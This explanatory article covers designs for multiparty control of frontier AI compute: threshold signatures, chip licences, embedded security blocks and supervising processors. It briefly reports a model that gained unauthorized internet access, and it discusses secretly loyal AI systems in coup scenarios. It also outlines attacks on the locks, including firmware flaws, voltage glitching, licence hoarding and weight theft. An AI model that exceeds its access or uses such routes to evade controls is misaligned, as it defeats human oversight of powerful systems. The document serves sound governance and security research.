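# Distributed control of AI compute: designs that stop any one party from running frontier AI alone

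## What it means that no one can run frontier AI alone

Distributed control of AI compute refers to proposals under which nobody could build the most capable AI systems, or keep them running, without the agreement of several independent parties. Those parties might be governments, regulators, auditors or companies. They might give their agreement through digital signatures that a chip checks before it starts work, or through votes on the board of a jointly owned company. No such arrangement governs a frontier AI cluster today. The firms that operate the largest clusters decide for themselves what to run on them, within the limits of their country's laws.

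### Compute, training, inference and weights

Compute means computing power. Frontier AI gets it from AI chips, which are specialised processors housed by the thousand in data centres. A set of chips that works as a single system is called a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why proposals to govern AI so often start with compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects, large numbers of them use a great deal of electricity, and very few companies can make the best ones.

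A developer first uses the cluster for training, in which a program works through large amounts of data and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until its predictions improve. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions. One inference takes far less compute than a training run, but popular services perform so many that inference accounts for most AI compute, according to Sastry and colleagues.

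The weights are a file. Anyone with a copy of it and enough chips can run the model, or many instances of it at once, without repeating the training.

### Why a cluster is also a workforce

Suppose one firm owns a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the data-centre chip that analysts use as a yardstick, all in one country. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100 equivalents, so the cluster holds about half a percent of it. Suppose also that this is enough for a frontier-scale workload, meaning a training run or deployment large enough to produce or operate the most capable AI systems of its time.

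In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimates that half an hour on one H100 matches an hour of expert human labour on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, the cluster would do 200,000 expert-hours of work every hour. Because it also runs at night and at weekends, it would match about 840,000 people working forty hours a week. This is a rough figure from a personal blog, and it depends heavily on the restriction to tasks already solved. A more careful estimate is still only good to an order of magnitude. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) compared the text that AI models process in a day with the text that a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. In the abstract of *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, they say that OpenAI's inference compute could support "tens of millions" of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks, but in the body of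 the Epoch AI article they use a figure of about 7 million.

The *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, goes much further. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Those systems would have to be far better than today's. The case for joint control requires only that a large cluster can replace a great many people whose cooperation a powerful person would otherwise need, so it doesn't depend on the forecast's date or number of copies.

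That replacement is one of three risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, stall or talk to journalists. An AI workforce that obeys one person removes the need to win them over. The other two factors are AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people's exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as cyber offence, weapons development and strategic planning.

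### Who might act alone

Unilateral use is one person, company or government running a frontier-scale workload without anyone else's consent. Forethought says leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to misuse such a position. In one of its scenarios, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems, leaving no human in the project who could object, and orders the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.

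Governments are harder to restrain than companies. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) think a private company is the least likely kind of developer to end up ruling everyone else, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. That check does not apply to the government itself. In the running example, the 100,000 chips are in one state's territory, which makes it the host state. A scheme that restrains only the firm would let whoever commands that state's police control the cluster.

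The two authors use a simple model to argue that several governments would be safer than one. Suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If *k* leaders would have to conspire, the chance falls to 0.2ᵏ, which for four leaders is 0.16%. This calculation assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent, but allied democracies tend to share crises and political trends. A 2% chance of some common cause that turns all four at once would be more than twelve times as large as the 0.16%. Still, the direction of the argument seems right, and it shows that safety depends on how many parties must join in before an action can go ahead, rather than how many take part in discussions.

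Unlike the other two, a thief doesn't need any of the developer's clusters. Sastry and colleagues point out that an attacker could take unreleased weights by hacking or through an insider and then run the model elsewhere, which would be very hard to detect because a single copy needs relatively little compute. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December 2026) that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from US companies, but he did not give evidence for this.

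### Four things that joint control is not

Monitoring lets others observe AI compute but doesn't let them control its use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, the act would direct the US export-control agency to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. If the country in the running case had imported its 100,000 chips from the United States, the agency could learn where they were but would gain no say in what the firm computed with them.

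A stop switch gives an outsider more power than that, since its holder can halt the work. But a dangerous run continues unless the holder finds out about it, decides to stop it and acts before it finishes, so a firm can avoid being stopped by being quick or discreet. Under a start permission, the chips stay idle until enough parties approve, so the firm has to persuade them first.

To a firm, licensing by one authority can look just like joint control, because the firm needs somebody's permission. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A single US agency decides whether to grant the licence. The US government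 has also restricted finished models. According to *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to disable both. No second party had to agree to these decisions. A firm and its regulator do count as two parties while they are at arm's length, but not if the government takes over the firm. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that to happen to a private project that gets close to AGI, an AI able to do essentially all economically useful work.

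Dispersed ownership means that many parties have chips and each can act alone. Compute is already dispersed to some extent, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about a tenth of the world's AI compute, or a little more, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks use separately from ownership, since many developers rent their clusters from cloud companies. Dispersal has some value, and Forethought thinks the danger of a coup is significantly higher with a single leading project than with several. But if ten firms have 100,000 chips each, any of them could use its chips without the consent of the other nine.

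### What the parties could share

Proposals for joint control cover one or more of four things: the chips, the weights, the sites and the organization that owns them. The proposals differ considerably in what they would prevent.

If the lock were on the chips, the 100,000 processors would do no work until enough keyholders approved. A keyholder is a person or body whose cryptographic approval counts towards an authorization. The firm's chief executive could then no longer launch a training run alone. A host state that seized the building couldn't either, unless it also got hold of the keys or found a way round the lock. But the lock would control only that cluster. The other 99.5% of the world's AI compute would run as before, and a thief who moved the weights to some of it could run the model without the keyholders' approval.

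Sharing control over the weights protects against a thief who copies them. If the firm keeps its best model encrypted and several parties each hold part of the key, a stolen copy is useless by itself, and the chief executive cannot run the model alone either. But the firm can still train a new model, because its chips are not under shared control and the divided key protects only the existing weights.

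Splitting chips between sites is a cruder way to distribute control. Suppose the firm moves half its chips to a second country. Neither host state could then seize more than 50,000, but each half would work without the other and, at the blogger's rate, still deliver 100,000 expert-hours an hour. The split creates joint control only if half the chips are too few for the job and the other half is hard to replace; otherwise, two parties could each act alone instead of one.

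Shared ownership would give other companies or governments a stake in the firm and a vote on its largest runs. A chief executive who respects company law could not then proceed without them, and the co-owners would have a right to information and could go to court. But the hardware would still work without the vote. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AI is powerful enough. The size of the stakes matters too, because an owner with more than half the votes on a simple-majority board needs nobody else's agreement.

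Some designs combine several of these objects because each one alone leaves a different gap. For example, the "Intelsat for AGI" plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shares sites, weights and ownership among several countries and adds stop switches.

### The 2024 proposal

The best-known statement of joint control over chips is a short passage in a paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper lists "multiparty control" as one of four ways to use compute to enforce rules. The other three are limits on how many chips can be networked together, remote disabling of chips that break the rules, and conditions that cloud companies impose on their customers.

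Manufacturers would modify the software and hardware of AI chips so that the chips start a workload only after all the designated parties have cryptographically signed it. Within one country, the signatories might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The proposal would give the parties digital "votes" and "vetoes" over how large amounts of compute are used, for risky inference jobs as well as training runs. It cites as a precedent permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that open only when several authorized people act together.

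The design allows the "start switch" to go either to multiple parties or to "a governing third party". Only the first option is joint control, because the second amounts to licensing by one authority. Since all parties must sign, any one of them can stop everything by refusing. The scheme therefore spreads power among the parties but, as the paper concedes, also gives each of them a great deal of power through its veto.

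The paper also notes that signatories cannot judge a training run without knowing something about it, and that some of what they need to know may be a trade secret. It suggests research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique by which a developer could prove a particular claim about the run and reveal nothing else. The passage does not address a further difficulty. A signature approves a workload before it starts, so it may do little to control what deployed AI workers do, because that depends on the instructions they receive afterwards.

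The paper calls multiparty control speculative and says that it may be justified "only in extreme scenarios". A note on the paper adds that no author necessarily agrees with every claim in it. Later work has repeated the idea more than developed it. Belfield, who co-wrote the paper, gives the idea two sentences in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), in a list of features that a treaty on secure chips could require.

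In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Monitoring through cloud companies' billing records is deployable now, as are export controls, which a single government decides. Off-switches built into chips still need research and development. Ansari gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest grade, "speculative", noting that "No prototype exists". According to Ansari, nobody has worked out how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, what happens when one of them does not answer, or how much delay the approvals would add.

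Meanwhile, AI companies decide for themselves when to start and stop training. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would put off its next large training run from November to January, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after one of them got unauthorized internet access. Each company can reverse its decision on its own. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September does not change this. It assigns audits to the companies' own boards (Görgen 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*) and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

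## How several keyholders jointly authorize a computation

The mathematics for a multiparty lock predates AI chips. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several people, and cryptographers have since worked out how a group can sign a message with a key that no member holds.

Joint approval usually uses m-of-n authorization, in which any m of the n keyholders, but no fewer, can approve an action. Suppose five bodies hold keys to the 100,000-chip cluster from the running example, and any three of them can approve its work. Three refusals then stop a computation, because only two keyholders remain to approve it. The blocking group, the smallest group of keyholders whose refusal stops an action, always has n − m + 1 members.

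### Splitting a secret

Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret is the number 5 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again at 0. Keyholder 1 gets the point (1, 8), keyholder 2 gets (2, 11) and keyholder 3 gets (3, 14). The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, which the dealer gives to nobody.

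Keyholders 1 and 2 see the line rise by 3 in one step, from 8 to 11, so one step before 8 it must be at 5, which is the secret. Keyholders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 in two steps, which is also 3 per step, so they get 8 − 3 = 5. Keyholders 2 and 3 go back two steps from 11 and get 11 − 6 = 5.

Keyholder 1 alone knows no more about the secret than an outsider. If the secret were 0, the line 0 + 8x would pass through (1, 8). If it were 12, the line 12 + 13x would pass through the same point, because 12 + 13 is 25, which is 8 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits the share. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share doesn't contain the missing information.

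To require three keyholders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. To require m keyholders, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree m − 1. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of about 76 digits, so that nobody can guess the secret.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

For AI chips, the secret would be a private signing key. Whoever has it can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A chip could store the public key and work only when it receives a message signed with the private key.

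If the keyholders pooled their shares to sign something, the computer that combined them would hold the whole key, and its owner could keep a copy and sign alone from then on. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), a document from the US standards institute, describes any single party with access to the key as a point of failure. The dealer is also a point of failure, since it knows the secret from the start and everyone has to trust it to delete the secret afterward.

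Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each keyholder picks a random line and sends every other keyholder one point on it. Say the three lines, modulo 17, are 9 + x, 7 + 4x and 6 + 15x. At x = 1, keyholder 1's own line has the value 10, and the other two keyholders send 11 and 4. These add up to 25, which is 8 modulo 17. The other two keyholders likewise get 11 and 14. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 5 + 3x. But nobody chose the 5 or has seen it. Real protocols also make participants publish data that lets others check their points, since a cheater could otherwise send useless ones.

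A threshold signature keeps the key split during signing too. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify one such method, FROST, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. It produces Schnorr signatures, whose main part is the number z = r + c·s, where s is the private key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a number that depends on the message. The keyholders can each compute a piece of z because the formula contains only addition and multiplication.

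In the toy example, keyholders 1 and 2 could recover the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. To sign without revealing their terms, 16 and −11, each keyholder multiplies its own term by c. If c is 2, the results are 32 and −22, which add up to 10, or c times the secret. Each keyholder also adds a random number to its result before sending it, so nobody can work out the share from it. The total is the signature that a single owner of the key would have made using the sum of the two random numbers as r.

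FROST produces a joint signature in two rounds. Each signer first publishes commitments to two random numbers, using two rather than one to defend against a forgery attack on earlier designs. A coordinator then sends the signers the message with all the commitments, collects their partial signatures and adds them up. A dishonest coordinator can prevent a signature but cannot forge one. It is more dangerous for a signer to use the same random numbers twice, because the other signers may then be able to recover the key.

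### One joint signature or several separate ones

A much simpler way to get joint approval is to give each keyholder its own ordinary key. The chip stores all five public keys and counts valid signatures until it reaches three.

Separate signatures show everyone who approved a computation. A threshold signature hides this, as *FedPoP* (2025) notes in its definition of the technique, so a government that had approved a disastrous training run could deny it unless someone had kept other records. A chip that checks one joint signature also couldn't enforce a treaty rule that one of the three approvals come from a civilian body, though a chip with five separate keys could. Nor could it detect a dealer who had kept a copy of the whole key, since the dealer's signatures would look exactly like joint ones.

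Separate keys also work with the hardware security modules that many governments and banks already own. These hardened devices store a key and sign messages without releasing it. According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), any standard module can make ordinary signatures, but the usual firmware can't compute a keyholder's piece of a threshold signature.

With a threshold signature, the chip needs only one public key, which can stay the same when the keyholders change. The old group can deal new shares of the same secret to its successors, though everyone then has to trust the former members to destroy their old shares. If chipmakers instead build five keyholders' separate public keys into the circuit, those keyholders can't be replaced for as long as the chip lasts. Separate signatures still look better for a few stable keyholders who sign once a week, because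 checking three signatures instead of one takes a chip almost no time and fewer things can go wrong.

### From request to expiry

The keyholders sign an operating licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed description of one, as part of a licensing system that chipmakers might add to existing AI chips through a firmware update. Petrie assumed a regulator would sign, but suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of them, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue a licence.

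Suppose that the firm wants to run its 100,000 chips for another week. It sends the keyholders a request that lists the chips and describes the work. The licence then needs four pieces of information:

- The device. Petrie's licences each name one chip, so that the firm can't use one licence on thousands of them. A licence could also name a whole cluster, if each chip had a reliable way of knowing which cluster it belonged to.
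- The work budget. Petrie counts clock cycles, and his sample licence allows 10¹⁵ of them. That is about a week for a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
- The expiry. Petrie's licence has no date and simply ends when the chip has used up the budget. A date would also cancel licences that the firm had saved for later, but the chip would need a clock that its owner can't turn back.
- A number that prevents reuse. In the 2024 design this is a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it used. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prefers to have the chip generate a random number, which goes out with the request and must come back in the licence.

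Saved licences would let a firm keep running computations after the keyholders had stopped approving them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators could demand a signed statement from the chip (an attestation) that it has used its old ones.

At least three keyholders must now sign exactly the same text. If one signs a version with half the budget, its signature doesn't count towards the original. The people at each keyholder decide once, and software then signs the 100,000 individual licences. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing, because otherwise they will sign anything the coordinator sends. Software can check the device list and the budget, but people have to judge whether the run is wise.

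The firm can pass the licences to the chips by any route, even on a storage device carried into a building with no internet connection, because any alteration would invalidate the signatures. Each chip checks that the signatures match the public keys it has stored, that the licence names this chip, that the budget is a sensible number and that the licence is new. It then records the serial number, adds the budget to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the chip computes. When it reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence and stops if it has none. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions a gentler option, in which the chip continues at reduced capacity. Both options work only if the hardware prevents the owner from tampering with the meter or the check.

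A licence of this kind limits how much a chip computes but lets the firm choose the program. Petrie intended this because he only wanted to switch chips on or off. But keyholders who approve a week of work on a medical model also approve whatever else the firm runs that week. To authorize a particular computation, they would have to put a fingerprint of the program into the licence, and the chip would have to compare it with the program it was running.

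### Start permissions and stop switches

Cutting a chip's network cable defeats a stop switch, but a chip that needs a licence stops when no message arrives. Petrie chose licences because he saw no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that may be in an unknown place, behind shielding and offline.

Because licences expire, a start permission also lets the keyholders stop work they have already allowed, by not renewing the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" for this reason. However, the pause takes effect only when the current licence expires. If the cluster's licences last a week and three of the five keyholders become alarmed on the first day, the run can continue for six more days. To halt it sooner, they would also need a stop switch.

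Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but then a broken connection could stop a cluster that everybody wanted to keep running. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. He also points out that if an attacker destroyed all the signing keys, the chips would never work again. Under a three-of-five rule, losing any three keys would be enough. He suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, although each backup could also be stolen.

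### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a different kind of licence in his essay *d/acc* (January 2025). He considered which regulation he would support if AI were very dangerous and superintelligence perhaps five years away. His first choice was liability for damage. If he were convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

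Manufacturers would put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military affiliation. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so once they were published, any operator in the world could use them. Buterin adds that the hardware could also demand a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Without a proof of this kind, the three bodies could withhold the signatures from the public and secretly send them to a favoured cluster.

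This is meant to prevent exemptions. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their own from any safety law. Under his scheme, a government that wanted to keep its military clusters running would have to let its rivals' clusters run too. The signatories also could not withhold approval to punish a particular company or country. He contrasts this with US export controls, which assume that only one side can be trusted.

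The drawback is that the signatories can't act against anyone in particular. If the firm in the running example began a reckless training run, they could stop its 100,000 chips only by stopping everyone else's, up to 200 times as many. They would probably hesitate to do that, and the firm would know it. Stolen chips would also get the same weekly signatures as legitimate ones. With Petrie's device-specific licences, a regulator that found chips missing during an inspection could stop licensing only those chips. But Buterin wants to avoid giving keyholders that power to discriminate, so a designer has to decide whether rogue operators or biased keyholders are the greater danger.

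Buterin's scheme also doesn't prevent unilateral use. In any week that the three bodies have signed for, a chief executive can start any training run without asking anyone. Any one of the bodies can stop the whole industry by not signing, and would do so by accident if it lost its key.

He argues that the scheme would place little burden on developers until somebody used it, and that it would not depend on the details of AI technology, unlike laws that apply above a certain training cost. He also argues that having to go online every week would be annoying enough to discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers. But he calls it a stopgap, because he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

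### Cryptography already in use

Threshold signatures already protect money on Ethereum. The network depends on validators, which are computers that vote on new entries in its record. A validator's owner loses part of a deposit if the validator breaks the rules. Buterin's *Native DVT for Ethereum staking* describes services such as ssv.network and Obol, which split a validator's key among several machines so that they sign jointly. The validator works correctly as long as more than two-thirds of the machines are honest.

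This is good evidence that joint signing works routinely, and validators sign far more often than once a week. It is weaker evidence about security, because much less money is at stake. A contributor to the same discussion puts the minimum deposit at a little over $100,000, while the cluster in the running example would cost billions and might attract attackers with the resources of a state. Buterin also finds the existing systems complicated to set up, and proposes that Ethereum simply count separate signatures, with up to 16 keys per validator. The contributor, who works on Obol, replied that his team had already made deployment much simpler and objected that the proposal would add traffic to Ethereum's main network.

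Official standards are less advanced. Connolly and colleagues state that their specification of FROST "is not a standard", and it does not cover distributed key generation. NIST, the US standards institute, finished its call for threshold schemes in January 2026. It then received 60 preview proposals over three rounds, covering encryption and other tools as well as signatures. When the last round of talks ended in October, NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full specifications and code. Brandão and Peralta expect an initial report on the submissions in about 2027, meant to inform later recommendations rather than set a standard.

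Quantum computers are a more serious problem for some of these schemes. FROST's security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. Ethereum's current scheme, BLS, has a similar weakness, and Buterin notes that the property that makes its signatures easy to combine also exposes them to quantum attack. An attacker with such a machine could work out the private key from the public key in any chip and issue unlimited licences without involving any keyholder. If the manufacturer had built the public key permanently into the circuit, nobody could replace the key.

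NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, and chips designed in the next few years could still be in use then. NIST has already standardized ordinary signatures that should resist quantum computers, so a chip that checks a list of separate signatures could use them now. Threshold versions are less developed, though at least three of the teams that answered NIST's call are working on one for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard. Until those designs mature, a chip could require both a FROST signature and a quantum-resistant one, so that a forger would have to break both.

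## What a chip must contain to obey several keyholders

An ordinary AI chip runs whatever its owner loads onto it, with or without signatures. For the five keyholders in the running example to control the 100,000 chips, each chip must contain a mechanism that checks for their approval and stops the work if it is missing. The firm has the chips in its own building, so the mechanism must also resist tampering by the firm. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out, chip security has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets, but in this case the users may be the attackers.

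Three designs are detailed enough to compare. One puts a licence check into a chip's existing firmware, another spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, and the third adds a separate processor to supervise the AI chip. James Petrie wrote or co-wrote the main papers on all three, so together the papers count as one expert opinion, not three, that such locks are feasible.

### A licence check in the firmware

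Firmware is the low-level code that starts a chip and manages its parts. Petrie's 2024 design puts the licence check in firmware because a chipmaker can update the firmware of chips it has already sold. The design depends on three hardware features.

A chip with firmware verification checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware every time it starts. If the owner removed the licence check from the firmware, the signature would no longer be valid and the chip would not start.

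Rollback protection stops the chip from running older firmware. Firmware released before the manufacturer introduced licences still has a genuine signature, so signature verification alone would accept it. The chip therefore stores a minimum version number, which can only increase, and rejects any firmware with a lower number.

The chip also needs secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner can't rewrite, to record the licences it has used. If the chip kept this record in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the contents, use up a licence, restore the copy and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny fuses that can change state only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly licence used up one fuse, a hundred fuses would last just under two years. Larger licences would make the fuses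 last longer, but the chip could also keep running for longer after the keyholders stopped issuing licences.

An owner might also tamper with the wires feeding the clock-cycle meter, so Petrie suggests comparing several readings and cancelling the licence's remaining budget if they disagree. Switching the chip off also erases that budget. To save it, the chip would need secure memory that it could rewrite constantly, which fuses can't provide. A firm that expects restarts will therefore want spare licences, which it could also hoard.

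The whole design depends on one check per chip. Disturbing an unprotected chip's voltage while it verifies the firmware can make it accept a false signature. Petrie's main defence is that such attacks are hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A firmware flaw would be more dangerous because exploiting it might take no equipment. If the manufacturer released a flawed version, any chip whose minimum version number still allowed it could run it indefinitely. The keyholders could refuse to license chips that had not installed the fix, but this would not help if the flaw let the owner skip the licence check.

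### Ten thousand locks on one chip

In his 2025 paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie replaces the single check with thousands of independent ones. Each is a small circuit, called a "security block", that controls a simple but essential part of the chip, such as some of the circuitry for addition or a switch that sends data left or right according to the first digit of an address.

A block's allowance is zero when the chip starts. A signed licence for the block's own random number raises the allowance, and every operation lowers it by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block's part of the chip stops working.

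Ten thousand blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100 chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates in a compact version. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks therefore need 400 million transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. A voltage attack that works on 99% of blocks would nearly always unlock a chip with one block, but on a chip with 10,000 it would leave about 100 parts of the chip disabled. A skilled programmer might route work around those parts, so Petrie wants auditors to confirm that every path through the chip passes several blocks. Attackers could also rewire circuits with a focused ion beam, but that would take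 thousands of precise edits on each chip, and the parts of an advanced chip are smaller than the most common tools can resolve.

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He considers it a more ambitious goal to resist a state that attacks the chips openly.

If all the blocks depend on the same key, a stolen signing key or a breakthrough against the signature scheme would release them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. This block contains 10,000 secret binary digits, and each monthly licence must include the digits at 50 randomly chosen positions. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most half of the digits and has to guess about 25 of the next 50. That leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations, which would take a year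 to try if the block allowed one attempt a second. The keyholders could divide the list of digits by Shamir's method and recover only the 50 they needed each time. But the factory that wrote the digits into the chip would have seen the whole list, so it would be a point of failure, like the dealer in Shamir's scheme.

Joint approval would also require many signatures. Each block generates its own random number, so renewing the licences once for 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each takes a billion licences. If licences lasted a week, every approving keyholder would have to produce about 1,650 signatures a second. Servers can do this, but a keyholder that wanted to keep its key offline and bring it out once a week couldn't. A designer could let one signature cover many blocks, but this would make the circuit slightly more complicated.

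### A processor that supervises the AI chip

The firmware check and the embedded blocks can switch a chip off, but they don't examine what it computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would do both. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works through the engineering for ARIA, a British government research agency.

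A guarantee processor is a small computer that sits beside the AI chip, monitors its work and blocks anything that breaks the rules. Because it is separate, its design could be made public for rival governments to inspect, even if the AI chip's design is a trade secret. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The developer would declare each operation, and the guarantee processor would recalculate random samples to check the declarations. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, they estimate that the list of declared operations would grow by a gigabyte every second, so no one device could store and check it all.

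In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into the AI chip. Nothing gets through without the guarantee processor's approval, so the designers don't have to understand or trust the AI chip's internals.

Interlocks could also enforce a licence for a whole cluster. The firm would first declare which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor would send its list of recipients to an outside authority, which could be the five keyholders, for approval. It would then encrypt everything its chip sends and give the decryption key only to the approved recipients. A chip that the firm added later would receive data it couldn't read. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the scheme would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's capacity for the fast links between neighbouring chips, and 0.5% for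 the slower connection to the wider network. However, anyone who broke into one guarantee processor could read or forge messages from every chip that sends data to it.

A secure enclosure protects both processors. Its walls might contain a fine conducting mesh, with sensors that detect cuts and a battery that keeps them running when the power is off. Joint control needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which destroys the chip if someone breaks in, for instance by discharging capacitors into it. A tamper-evident enclosure only preserves signs of a break-in for inspectors, and a firm or state that has openly broken an agreement doesn't care whether they find them.

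IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance, but an AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break into today's best enclosures.

Repairs are another difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate per chip, the 100,000-chip cluster would have more than 50 interruptions a day. If each chip had its own enclosure, technicians could replace a failed chip and its enclosure together. A larger enclosure would be quicker to design, but technicians would have to open it for repairs or leave failed chips inside.

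Petrie and Aarne's preferred shortcut is the network card, which connects AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Third parties could replace it without redesigning the AI chip. Amazon already fits its own cards to some Nvidia systems and uses them as security barriers.

However, not all data passes through a network card. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 chips exchange data over their own fast links and use the cards to reach other racks. By blocking the cards, the keyholders could split 100,000 such chips into about 1,400 isolated racks, which would probably end a frontier training run. But any model small enough for one rack could keep running there. A lock on the network card therefore looks much better at stopping training than at stopping a workforce of AI systems the firm has already trained.

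### Cost, lead time and prototypes

The firmware check is the quickest and cheapest of the designs. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that in the best case chipmakers could have it on new and existing chips within a year. He based this on public documents, which suggest that the H100 has the necessary hardware features. He thinks the check would be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because it doesn't have to detect what kind of work the chip is doing. But the estimate covers only the engineering after a chipmaker has decided to cooperate, and only the manufacturer can sign the new firmware.

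Embedded blocks take up half a percent of the chip's area and require some design effort, but nobody can add them to a finished chip. The same is true of flexHEG if its parts go inside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Using Epoch AI's figures, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to make the old one useless for frontier work. If chipmakers began at the start of 2027, unlocked chips would stop mattering sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. Until then, a firm that wanted to avoid the keyholders could use older hardware.

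An add-on version of flexHEG might be ready in two to four years if it is easy to integrate. Petrie and Aarne suggest a project of $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years before integration. A frontier cluster costs far more. But their plan is to develop a tamper-evident enclosure first and a self-destructing one later, so the budget would not cover everything that joint control requires. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but even by their own estimates that required an immediate start and no serious setbacks.

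Working hardware exists only for parts of this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand as a precedent. Under that scheme, customers must buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel chips. This shows that a licence check can work in a commercial product, though Intel sells the licences itself.

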